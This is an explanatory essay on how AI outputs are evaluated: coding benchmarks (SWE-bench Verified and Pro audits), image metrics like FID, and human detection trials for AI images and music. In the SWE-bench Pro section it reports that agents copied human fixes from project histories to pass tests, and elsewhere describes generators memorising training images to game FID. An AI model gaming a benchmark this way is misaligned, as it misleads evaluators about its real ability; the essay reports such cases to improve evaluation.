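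Gold patches score 100% on the automated tests by design, yet the maintainers would have sent back nearly a third of them, which is a problem for anyone who treats the human fix as the standard. Most of the objections seem to have been small, because the maintainers rated the gold patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being ready to merge. Personal taste probably matters too. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where one maintainer did all the reviewing.

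The researchers don't conclude that the models couldn't write patches that maintainers would accept. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises, and better instructions might have fixed many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some gold patches, since the code was already in their projects. The apparent widening of the gap over time largely disappeared when the researchers counted only models that had been the best available at their release. Newer models might do better.

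### How often the tests reject a good fix

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the automated tests. They found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%), which seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 59.4%.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, where most of the unfair tests are likely to be. As a share of the whole benchmark, its figure is 16%, which could be an underestimate because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. The maintainers' figure of one in 27 is also very uncertain. It is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%, and the researchers hadn't picked the 31 patches at random.

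The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a problem's tests could reject a correct fix. The maintainers asked whether they would merge particular patches, many of which may have been wrong. Suppose a patch fixed the diagram tool in clumsy code and failed the test because it had no function called `get_annotation`. OpenAI would count the test as unfair, but a maintainer who disliked the code would still reject the patch, so the test result would look correct.

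*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check all 500 problems. Each judge read the issue and the tests and decided whether every reasonable fix would pass. If both said no, the paper flagged the problem as unfair. Among problems that people had already assessed, this method flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones.

The judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. In the three projects from the maintainer study, they flagged 22 of 95 problems, also 23%, so the maintainers' set wasn't unusually fair. The figure is higher than OpenAI's 16% partly because it includes problems that most agents solve. A test that accepts only one of several reasonable choices does little harm if nearly everyone makes that choice.

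To see whether unfair tests had rejected real patches, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests on the flagged problems, then reran 2,186 failed patches from 30 leading agents, and 61% passed. In one case, a user had asked for pylint, a Python code checker, to store its data in a standard place and had specified which folder to use. The original test accepts only a different folder. All 30 agents had failed this problem, but their patches all passed once the test accepted other locations.

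The 61% is an upper limit, because a looser test also accepts more wrong patches. The new pylint test, for example, would accept a temporary folder that the user hadn't asked for. When Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed, and most of those they inspected had missed a case related to the reported bug.

Even if all the newly passing patches were correct, false rejections would have lowered the scores of the two top-ranked agents by only about 8 percentage points. *SWE-ABS* caught enough wrong patches to lower its top agent's score by almost 17 points. For the strongest agents in these two studies, then, the original tests seem to have added more points by accepting wrong patches than they removed by rejecting correct ones. But the errors don't cancel out neatly, since looser tests would change the rank of 28 of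 the 30 agents and stricter tests moved the top one down to fifth.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released the year before. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to address both memory and unfair tests. To reduce the chance that models had trained on the code, they used private programs bought from startups and public ones whose licences discourage companies from using them in commercial products. They also chose larger tasks, whose gold patches average 107 lines across four files.

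To make the tests fairer, they added a list of requirements to each problem, based on the gold patch and the tests. If a test checks for a particular error message, the requirements include that message, and if it calls a new function, the model is given the function's name. In this form, the pyreverse problem would have included the name `get_annotation`.

GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public problems when the instructions included the extra information for matching the human fix, and 8.4% when they didn't. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid fixes. But the requirements also explain what to build, which makes the job easier, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

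The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems. Many had tests that barely checked the requested feature. One problem required a way to register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but its tests supplied an email address every time. In another, the original programmer had made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The project later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so a model has to repeat the bug to pass.

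OpenAI then audited the 731 public problems itself, after the best score on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher who checked their work judged 200 of these broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation. In one example, from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two.

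OpenAI's explanation applies to every benchmark built this way. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution. People working on a project can also clear up a vague request by talking to each other, which a model taking the test can't do.

Other audits of the same 731 problems give different totals, mainly because they count different things.

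| Audit | Share of problems | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | 15–24% | Problems that are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or have narrow tests |
| OpenAI | 27% (agents) and 34% (engineers) | Problems with serious flaws, including tests that are too weak |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 35% | Problems whose tests would reject some reasonable fix |
| Dan and colleagues | 66% | Problems that needed any repair or had to be removed |

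The last figure comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised version from Scale AI and Reflection AI. It is the highest partly because it includes 223 problems where the team changed only technical files used in grading, such as the scripts that run the tests, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the problems had been giving wrong results. The audits are hard to compare more closely because OpenAI didn't publish which problems it considered broken, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without the results of such checks.

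Dan and colleagues repaired 391 problems and removed 89, leaving 642. They required the instructions to describe any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the gold patch achieves it. In one problem, the instructions told the model to use a folder's name, which gave "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The repaired instructions tell the model to remove the ".app" ending. They dropped problems whose tests depended on how the original programmer had written the code, because explaining what those tests required would have given away the solution.

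They then checked each repair from their main audit by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original problem nor the gold patch, write a fix from the new instructions. They kept the repair only if that fix passed. This directly checks for false rejections, although a different engineer might have made a choice that the tests don't allow.

Agents had also been looking up the answers. The analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 of the problems it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those problems. The new version removes the records of past changes and blocks internet access while the agent works.

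Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the revised problems, so the tests wrongly reject at most 0.6% of its patches. The score doesn't show how many of its passing patches a maintainer would reject, or how many of the fixes it remembered from training.

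## Images: matching a collection and fooling the eye

Researchers can't test a generated image by running it, as programmers can with a bug fix, so they have mostly judged image generators in two other ways. They compare a large collection of generated images with a large collection of photographs, or they show people single images and ask whether each one is real. A generator could do well on both tests and still draw four dogs when someone asked for five, so researchers also check whether an image shows what the user asked for.

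### How the Fréchet distance works

The usual way to compare collections of images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which dates from 2017. A lower score means the two collections are more alike. Generated images are normally compared with the photographs the generator learned from. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) describe the three-step calculation in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*.

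The evaluator first runs every image through Inception-v3, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of a dataset called ImageNet, such as "seat belt" and "bow tie". The evaluator keeps 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it outputs a category, and discards the category. These numbers are the image's *features*.

Next, the evaluator averages each feature over the collection to get a list of means, m. A table called the covariance, S, records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The means and the covariance define a Gaussian, or bell curve, in 2,048 dimensions. The evaluator fits one Gaussian to the photographs and another to the generated images, usually using about 50,000 images for each.

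The last step is to measure how far apart the two Gaussians are:

FID = ‖m1 − m2‖² + Tr(S1 + S2 − 2(S1 S2)^(1/2))

The first term is the squared distance between the two lists of means. In the second term, the power of 1/2 is a square root for tables, and Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. This term is 0 when the two covariances are identical.

The formula is much simpler with only one feature. Each covariance is then a single number, the square of the standard deviation s, and the second term becomes s1² + s2² − 2 s1 s2. So

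distance = (m1 − m2)² + (s1 − s2)²

Suppose the feature is brightness, and the photographs have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A generator whose images have a mean of 53 and a standard deviation of 6 scores 3² + 4², or 25. Of this penalty, 9 points come from the images being too bright on average and 16 from their brightness varying too little.

A score of 0 doesn't mean the collections are the same. Suppose half of the photographs have a brightness of 40 and the other half 60. A generator produces images with a brightness of 50 three-quarters of the time, 30 one-eighth of the time, and 70 one-eighth of the time. Both collections have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the distance is 0. But no generated image has the same brightness as any photograph, so the total variation distance is 1 and a judge who measured brightness could identify every image. *MIND* (2026),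 which proposes a replacement for FID, lists this problem among FID's drawbacks.

### Copying the training images

A system that returns its own training photographs has the same means and covariance as the reference, so it should score almost perfectly. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, confirmed this by comparing such a copier with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator paired with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The copier had an FID of 0.51 and the GAN 38.6.

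They then used photographs that neither system had seen as the reference, and the copier still won by 5.63 to 38.6. A lookup table would fail MirrorCode's hidden tests, but this copier still scores well against hidden photographs because the ones it returns come from the same source, so the two sets have similar means and covariances.

Gulrajani and colleagues proposed training a new network to tell each generator's images from real ones, and using its success as the score. The network can learn to recognise the limited set of images that a copier keeps returning. The copier scored 14.7 against unseen photographs and the GAN scored 12.9, where lower is better. This method is closer to the definition of distinguishability, which depends on the best possible judge, but evaluators have to train a new network for every generator they test.

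Some people who compete on FID copy the training photographs. *On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest on the website Kaggle that gave entrants 20,579 photographs of dogs and asked for 10,000 new dog pictures. The contest drew 924 teams and more than 11,000 entries. The organisers expected copying, so they made the FID worse for any entry whose pictures were too similar, on average, to the nearest training photographs.

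Some entrants submitted the training photographs anyway. Others built GANs to memorise them. They taught the second network to recognise the training photographs and nothing else, then trained the generator until that network classified its pictures as matches. Some copies differed enough from the originals to avoid the penalty, so the organisers read the code of the top 1,000 entries.

### Matching features without improving the pictures

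Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found a way to lower FID without copying anything. They first mapped which parts of a generated portrait most affected the score, and these were mostly outside the face. FID uses features from a network trained on ImageNet, which has no category for people or faces, so the features record things like seat belts and bow ties.

The researchers then generated 250,000 faces and drew 50,000 of them, favouring images that brought the collection's features closer to those of the real photographs. FID fell by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78. For pictures of places it fell by 72%. The generator hadn't changed, and the favoured faces had visible flaws about as often as the others. When they took features from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, the distance for the faces fell by only 4%.

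Developers can exploit this weakness without meaning to. Projected FastGAN was trained with the help of a network already trained to recognize ImageNet's categories. It reached about the same FID as an older model, StyleGAN2, although its faces were more distorted. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still think FID is reliable for tracking a single training run, but advise caution when using it to compare generators built in different ways.

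Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID with human judgement on a much larger scale. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at images from 41 generators, one at a time, and said whether each was real, giving 207,000 answers in total. On three of the four datasets, the images they found hardest to tell from real ones came from diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney work this way. But FID often ranked GANs above diffusion models.

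FID also rewards variety, which nobody can judge from one image, but differences in variety didn't explain the disagreement. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a newer network trained on images without category labels, largely removed the disagreement. So the problem was mostly Inception's features, and FID's formula worked reasonably well with better ones.

Better features don't solve the problem of copying, because copied images match the reference images whichever network computes the features. Stein and colleagues also tested three measures meant to detect memorization. For two of the measures, they replaced the training images with images the generators had never seen and so couldn't have memorized. The scores hardly changed, so both measures were mostly responding to something other than memorization. Stein and colleagues recommend searching for the copies directly.

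### What image models have memorized

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues carried out such a search. They took the 350,000 images that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, used their captions as prompts and generated 500 images from each. The model starts from different noise each time, so its pictures should normally vary. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected that the model had memorized an image and checked the training data for it.

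Researchers found 94 near-copies of training images by comparing pixels, and about a dozen more by eye. Most showed a recognizable person. Google's Imagen had memorized more, reproducing 23 of its 1,000 most repeated training images.

The 94 copied images came from less than 0.03% of the captions the researchers tried, even though they chose captions where copying was most likely. But they counted only images that closely matched a single training image. They excluded a recognisable portrait of Barack Obama by Stable Diffusion because it wasn't close to any one photograph. The result suggests that near-exact copies are rare, but it doesn't show how much the models reuse training images in looser ways.

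They also trained small diffusion models and tested them at different stages of training. As FID improved, it became easier to work out which images a model had trained on. Their test identified 7% of the training images at first and nearly all of them by the end, while wrongly flagging 1% of other images. Developers who trained for a lower FID would also have increased this leakage, and they could not have detected it from the FID score.

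Removing repeated images from the training data doesn't stop all copying. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, got near-copies from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, and from systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Many of these copies kept most of the original but changed some parts, so a simple pixel comparison could miss them. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that such searches have relied on help like known captions or access to the training images. Outsiders have neither for many commercial models.

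### What researchers use now

Nothing has fully replaced FID. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (October 2026) still called it a standard tool, but warned that the number of images can change which generator scores better. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) adds that FID is sensitive to how the evaluator resizes and compresses the images. In extreme cases, damaging the images can improve the score.

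Researchers now often report other measures alongside it. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026), for example, uses three. The kernel inception distance compares the same features without assuming they follow a bell curve. Precision estimates how realistic the images are, and recall estimates how much of the real variety they cover, so realistic images can't make up for poor variety. *APEX* (2026) and *MIND* propose new distances.

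A new distance can still depend heavily on the choice of reference images. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) found that the score depended on the reference photographs even when they used DINOv2's features or the kernel distance.

In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training a generator directly to lower its FID. They also devised a broader score, FDr6, which uses six networks. For each network, they divide the generated images' distance from the training photographs by the distance for a separate set of real photographs. They then average the six ratios, so real photographs score 1. The table shows their results for the generator JiT-B.

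| Images | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate set of real photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| JiT-B before the extra training | 3.71 | 15.65 |
| After training on Inception's features | 0.76 | 22.48 |
| After training on three networks' features | 1.00 | 5.53 |

Training on Inception's features cut FID by 80%, to less than half the score of real photographs, but made the broader score worse. FDr6 also got worse for the two larger versions of JiT, though it improved for two other families of generators. The extra training also made JiT generate each image in one step instead of 50. That change can't be the main reason FDr6 got worse, because the version trained on three networks' features also used one step and its FDr6 improved greatly.

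Those three networks are among the six in FDr6, so the generator had been trained on half of the test. Yang and colleagues kept CLIP out of training altogether so they could check whether the improvement carried over to another network. When they trained a different generator on the same three networks' features, its CLIP ratio fell from 23.30 to 9.81, so much of the improvement did carry over.

Even so, people preferred real photographs to images from the strongest generator in the study, whose FID was 0.77. A better FID than that of real photographs shows only that a generator has surpassed them on what FID measures, not that it has matched them overall. The same caution applies to GPT-4.5 beating real people at seeming human.

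### Asking people whether an image is real

Microsoft researchers ran one of the largest human trials as an online game. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed a week of play from August 2024, in which about 12,500 people made 287,000 judgements. Each game showed 15 images, one at a time, drawn at random from about 350 real photographs and 700 AI images. The AI images came from generators such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion, and the researchers deliberately mixed easy and hard ones.

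Players were right 62% of the time, which the researchers describe as slightly better than flipping a coin. This is worse than a player would have done by answering "AI" every time, which would have scored about 67% because about two-thirds of the images were AI-generated. Players still had some ability to tell the images apart. They identified 63% of the AI images and about 59% of the real ones, so they would have been right about 61% of the time with equal numbers of each.

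The images were not indistinguishable, however. Microsoft's own detector identified more than 95% of both kinds correctly.

Players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. The three images they misjudged most often were all real photographs. Players were right only 12.6% of the time about a picture of American troops in Afghanistan. Its unusual light and apparently frozen helicopter blades made it look artificial. Roca and colleagues think people have learned to associate AI with a polished, studio-like style. Someone who judges by that style will reject a striking photograph and accept an AI image that looks like an amateur snapshot.

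In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander ran a similar test with art. *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the results from 11,000 people who each sorted fifty pictures into human and AI. The median score was 60%. Alexander had warned them not to judge by style, but they did. Given an even mix of human and AI pictures, they would have called 75% of the 19th-century art human, compared with 31% of the digital art. They judged all the AI-made Impressionist pictures to be human and the only human-made one, a painting by Gauguin, to be AI.

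Alexander concludes that AI artists pass the Turing test easily, because the average AI picture fooled 40% of people, above the 30% Turing gave. But Turing offered that figure as a forecast, not a pass mark, as Temtsin and colleagues argued in a discussion of chatbots.

Participants also chose a favourite picture. AI made the two most popular, even among the 1,278 people who said they most disliked AI art. That result doesn't depend on whether participants could identify the source, and may be more useful to someone who wants a picture for the wall.

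### Images, time and expertise

These percentages depend heavily on which images the organisers choose. Alexander left out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided the familiar style of DALL-E. He also left out human pictures with readable text or complicated poses, which would have shown that a person made them. He says the test shows that people struggle with subtle differences in style and quality, but doesn't represent the images people usually come across.

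*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) also used difficult cases, mixing real images with AI counterparts made with Midjourney. The 165 participants were right 54% of the time and took an average of 7.3 seconds per image. The title makes a general claim, but the result applies to images selected to be hard.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) tested how viewing time affects people's ability to tell AI images from real photographs, showing images for randomly chosen lengths of time. After one second, people were right about 72% of the time on both kinds of image. After five seconds, they were right 77% of the time on both. With 20 seconds, they identified 82% of the AI images but did no better on the real ones than they had at five seconds. People may use the extra time to find mistakes in AI images, such as an extra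 finger, while real photographs have no similar detail to show that they are real.

With only one second of viewing, these participants scored 18 points higher than Pavão's. Longer viewing helps, but the difference between the two studies probably comes mainly from the images.

Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* reports that the viewing-time study had more than 50,000 participants, some of whom identified only 32% of the AI images while others identified all of them. Part of that range is due to luck, because many participants judged only a few images. For example, someone who is right 75% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting seven out of seven.

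Expertise seems to help a little. In Alexander's test, professional artists scored 66%, getting about three more pictures out of fifty right than the average participant. Artists who also hated AI art scored 68%. Five people got 49 right, far more people than chance would produce. Having seen a lot of AI images may not help as much, since *Human vs. AI* (2024) found no statistically significant effect in earlier trials.

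A digital artist who tried an early version of Alexander's test explained how one picture was recognizable as AI-generated. It showed an ancient gate covered in ornaments that didn't depict anything, and the left column had a doorway while the right one didn't. The artist said that human painters leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be. Most people who liked the picture presumably hadn't looked closely enough at the ornaments to notice the problem.

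### Faces that look more real than photographs

People do worse than chance at telling some AI-generated faces from real ones. *AI Hyperrealism*, a 2023 paper in the journal *Psychological Science*, showed 124 people photographs of White people and White faces generated by StyleGAN2. The participants judged the AI faces to be human more often than the real ones, and about two-thirds of the time, according to SciTechDaily. Microsoft's players were also wrong more than half the time on GAN faces.

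A second experiment, with 610 people, examined the cause. The AI faces differed from the real ones, but people misread the differences. For example, the University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces* reports that the AI faces tended to be better proportioned, which people took as a sign of a real person. A computer program that used the same characteristics could tell the faces apart accurately. The participants who made the most mistakes were the most confident.

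This doesn't hold for all AI faces. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* used faces from a diffusion model, including Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces, and people called the real faces real more often than the AI ones. That study changed both the generator and the mix of faces, so it can't show which made the difference.

Trials with people also lag behind the newest generators. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) tested portraits from models available in July 2025. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested automatic detectors on images from the newer GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, and the detectors did worse than on images from older generators. People may well do worse too, but the detector results don't establish that, because detectors can use traces that people can't see.

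### Checking what the image shows

A user who asks for five cars on a street can count them without comparing the picture to a photograph. GenEval, a benchmark of 553 short prompts, automates this kind of check. *DraCo* (2025) lists GenEval's six categories: one object, two objects, counting, colours, positions, and giving the right colour to each of several objects. An object detector, Mask2Former, identifies the objects in each picture. If it finds four cars when the prompt asked for five, the picture fails, however realistic it looks.

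An image generator can produce realistic images and still follow prompts poorly, as results for SDXL show. In Microsoft's game, real photographs in which SDXL had replaced one object fooled players more than half the time. On GenEval, SDXL drew a single requested object 98% of the time, but it drew the right number of objects only 39% of the time and put them in the right positions 15% of the time.

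In June 2022, Alexander bet that by June 2025 an image generator would follow at least three of five complicated prompts in every detail. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports that DALL-E 2 failed in 2022, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney still fell short in January 2024, and ChatGPT 4o clearly succeeded in June 2025. So in 2024, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney pictures were passing as photographs in Microsoft's game, even though generators from both families couldn't reliably draw what these prompts described.

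As generators improved, GenEval's detector became a problem. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making images follow prompts more closely, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 of the paper's images that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (84%) matched their prompts. If it was right, these were false rejections. *EPIC* attributes them to "drift", in which a judge stays the same while the images it judges change.

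GPT-5.5 may have been too lenient, and it checked only images that had failed, so the audit couldn't find any that GenEval had wrongly passed. The developers left their reported score unchanged and relied mainly on GenEval 2, a newer version designed to deal with drift.

Other successors test more than objects. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) has 2,440 prompts and also covers legible text, style and reasoning. *DynEval* (2026) scores an image's quality together with how well it fits the prompt. *GenOlympiad* (2026) is meant to test the limits of the newest models.

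*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses a newer kind of judge for OneIG-Bench, a model that can read images and answers questions about each picture. Some questions depend on others, so if the model finds no hat, the picture gets no credit for the hat being red. The researchers repeated the scoring with a second model, in case the result depended on one judge's mistakes.

They also asked four yes/no questions about visual styles that the prompt hadn't requested. A picture with five cars and an unwanted sunset would pass a checklist of requested objects, so an evaluator who cares about such additions has to check for them separately.

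### When realism isn't what the user needs

FID can even get worse as images follow their prompts better. Many generators have a setting called guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) reports that turning it up made individual images match their prompts better but worsened FID. Part of the reason is probably a loss of variety, since Stein and colleagues found that strong guidance made one model's images more convincing but more alike. That doesn't matter to someone who wants a single picture of a dog, but it might matter a lot to someone generating thousands of pictures to train another system.

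The choice of test therefore depends on how people will use the images. *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content* compared AI pictures of food with real photographs for use in psychology experiments. People rated the two similarly for healthiness and calories, but found the AI food less realistic and were less willing to eat it. A researcher studying how people estimate calories could use the AI pictures, so it would be a mistake to reject them for looking artificial. A researcher studying appetite would need something closer to real photographs.

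A restored photograph has to match one particular original. Sun, Yin and Dong (2026), in *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, found that people consistently preferred Nano Banana 2's restorations. But the model tended to exaggerate details and introduce some that were inconsistent with the original, and neither the user studies nor the usual quality scores captured this well. If the photograph is of someone's grandmother, approving a sharp, convincing restoration that shows a slightly different woman is a false acceptance. To catch the error, the judge needs to see the original, or at least to have known the grandmother.

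## Music: blind listening tests and resemblance to an artist

In some tests, computer-generated music has to pass for the work of a particular composer or singer, not just for human work. An early example involved Johann Sebastian Bach and Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), a program that the American composer David Cope began writing in the early 1980s.

### EMI's Bach

As Garcia (2015) recounts in *Algorithmic Music*, Cope got stuck on an opera he had agreed to write, so he tried to make a program, EMI, that would compose in his own style. He later gave it works by Bach, Chopin and others. EMI searched a composer's pieces for characteristic patterns of harmony and rhythm, then recombined them. Cope wanted music in the same style that didn't exactly repeat any of the originals.

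In 1997 the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces to an audience at the University of Oregon. One was by Bach, one was by the computer program EMI, and one was an imitation of Bach by Kerner's husband, Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. *Music by the numbers* (Johnson, 1997) reports that the audience took EMI's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's.

Kerner played all three pieces, so nobody could identify the computer by its playing, much as typed answers in Turing's game keep the judge from hearing the players' voices. Having a human pianist probably helped EMI, because a computer-controlled piano had performed the pieces on its first album, and the first three reviews complained mainly that the playing was stiff.

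The contest was also very small, with one piece by each composer, and neither account gives the number of votes. Cope had EMI write thousands of works, including 5,000 chorales in Bach's style, so one success is little evidence of how good a typical piece was. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who presided over the contest, thought three seconds of EMI's imitations sounded like Bach, but 20 or 30 seconds made no sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet.

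Even so, EMI troubled Hofstadter. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he quotes his own earlier view that it was "grotesque" to expect a cheap music box to produce what Chopin or Bach might have written. His one comfort was that EMI took its styles from existing composers. Cope told Radiolab (2010) that there was "nothing intelligent" about the program, and that he could have done the same work by hand in ten years. EMI's success in Oregon is evidence that a program can reuse Bach's patterns convincingly, but not that it could have invented a style of its own.

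### A new song by a particular artist

Unlike Bach, a living artist can supply new pieces for comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers about when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. One was to produce a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. The combined forecast gave this at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, so the milestone could be reached without anyone releasing such a song.

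The song must pass for a new one, because experienced listeners would recognise a copy of an old one. It presumably has to imitate the singer's voice and the sound of the recordings as well as the songwriting. A mediocre song in a perfect copy of the voice might therefore pass where a superb song in the wrong voice would fail. The Oregon contest avoided this problem by having one pianist play all the pieces.

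Grace and colleagues didn't specify how many listeners should take part, how many songs they should hear or how close to chance their answers should be. They also didn't rule out human help. Several other tasks, such as building a payment website, require the AI to work "without more input from humans", but the song task doesn't. A lab could therefore generate 1,000 songs, have a producer choose the best one and test only that.

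The song also doesn't have to be good, since a convincing imitation of a dull Taylor Swift song would count. Because artists change, a real new song may sound less like the artist's earlier work than a cautious imitation does. Fans might then choose the imitation as the real one, as interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over real people.

One milestone in the same survey, creating a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, doesn't require resemblance to any artist. This is closer to a test of function, if the purpose of a song is to be popular. But people can manipulate charts. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and the creative economy, describes an AI-generated track that replaced the singer Tyla at the top of Billboard's Afrobeats chart in May 2026. An unusually large share of the track's streams came from automated traffic, so its stream count is poor evidence that people liked it.

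### What the 97% figure means

The listening trials that get the most attention ask only whether a track is AI-generated and don't use a named artist. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people couldn't tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music, based on an Ipsos survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries. Each person heard three tracks, two by AI and one by people, and tried to decide which were fully AI-generated. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

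Deezer's announcement doesn't include the scoring rule, but O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* (The Verge) that participants failed unless they got all three tracks right. Someone guessing on each track would do that one time in eight (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2), so 87.5% of people who guessed would fail, and even people with a fairly good ear would often fail.

| Chance of being right about each track | Share of people who would fail |
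|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 87.5% |
| 60% | 78% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 80% | 49% |
| 90% | 27% |

These figures assume that each answer is independent of the others. The actual result was worse than any of them. About 270 of the 9,000 participants got everything right, whereas about 1,125 would have if everyone had guessed at random. That gap is far too large to be bad luck, so the participants can't all have been guessing at random.

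Respondents may have been unable to hear any difference and assumed that most music is human. If they called each track AI one time in five, regardless of its origin, their chance of getting both AI tracks and the human track right would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, which almost exactly matches the survey. Or they may have heard a difference but misread it, like the judge who takes typos as a sign of a human writer. The 97% figure can't show which explanation is right.

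It also shows little about how often people were right about a single track. Average accuracy could be anywhere from 3%, if everyone who failed got all three tracks wrong, to 68%, if they all got two right.

O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people. One of them got all three right, and together they were right about 43% of the time, which is compatible with guessing given only 30 answers. Several said they had called one song human because it was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap. A survey that records only the answers would count them among those who can't tell the difference, even though they had heard it.

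The survey supports the claim that very few people sorted these three rock tracks correctly. It is much weaker evidence about AI music in general, especially since the only human track was a 55-year-old recording. The headline spread without these details. The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) called AI music "virtually undetectable", and *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026), a research paper on detectors, repeats the 97% figure as a finding about listeners in general.

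### Listening to songs in pairs

A more careful study, *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), gave people pairs of songs, one by a person and one by AI. The AI songs came from a Reddit forum where people share music they have made with Suno, a service that turns written prompts into songs, so the researchers couldn't favour songs that suited their argument. The human songs came from a collection of independent artists' music dating from 2019, before Suno existed.

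Each participant heard four pairs of songs. Two were random combinations, and two came from a set of ten pairs that the researchers had chosen for their similarity, first with software and then by listening. The researchers added a fifth pair to check whether participants were paying attention: the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a song that began with a statement that it wasn't human. Of the 653 people who started, the researchers kept the 308 who recognised the Beethoven and didn't know any of the other songs.

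People could answer that the first song was AI, the second, both or neither, or that they couldn't say. As with Deezer's survey, the result depends heavily on how the researchers count these answers. When people picked out one song, they were right 60% of the time (53% for random pairs and 66% for similar ones). But 43% of answers didn't pick out one song and were always wrong, so people were right only 34% of the time overall. Someone choosing among the five options at random would have been right 20% of the time, so the 34% doesn't mean that people did worse than guessing.

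Figueiredo and colleagues did not find that listeners could tell AI music from human-made music in random pairs. Their conclusion that listeners can't do so is too strong, because roughly 350 answers are too few to rule out a true accuracy above 55%.

Similar songs were easier to tell apart, probably because songs in different genres differ in many ways unrelated to AI, which can distract the listener. If both are slow electronic tracks with a female singer, the remaining differences are more informative. For similar pairs with lyrics, accuracy rose to 75%.

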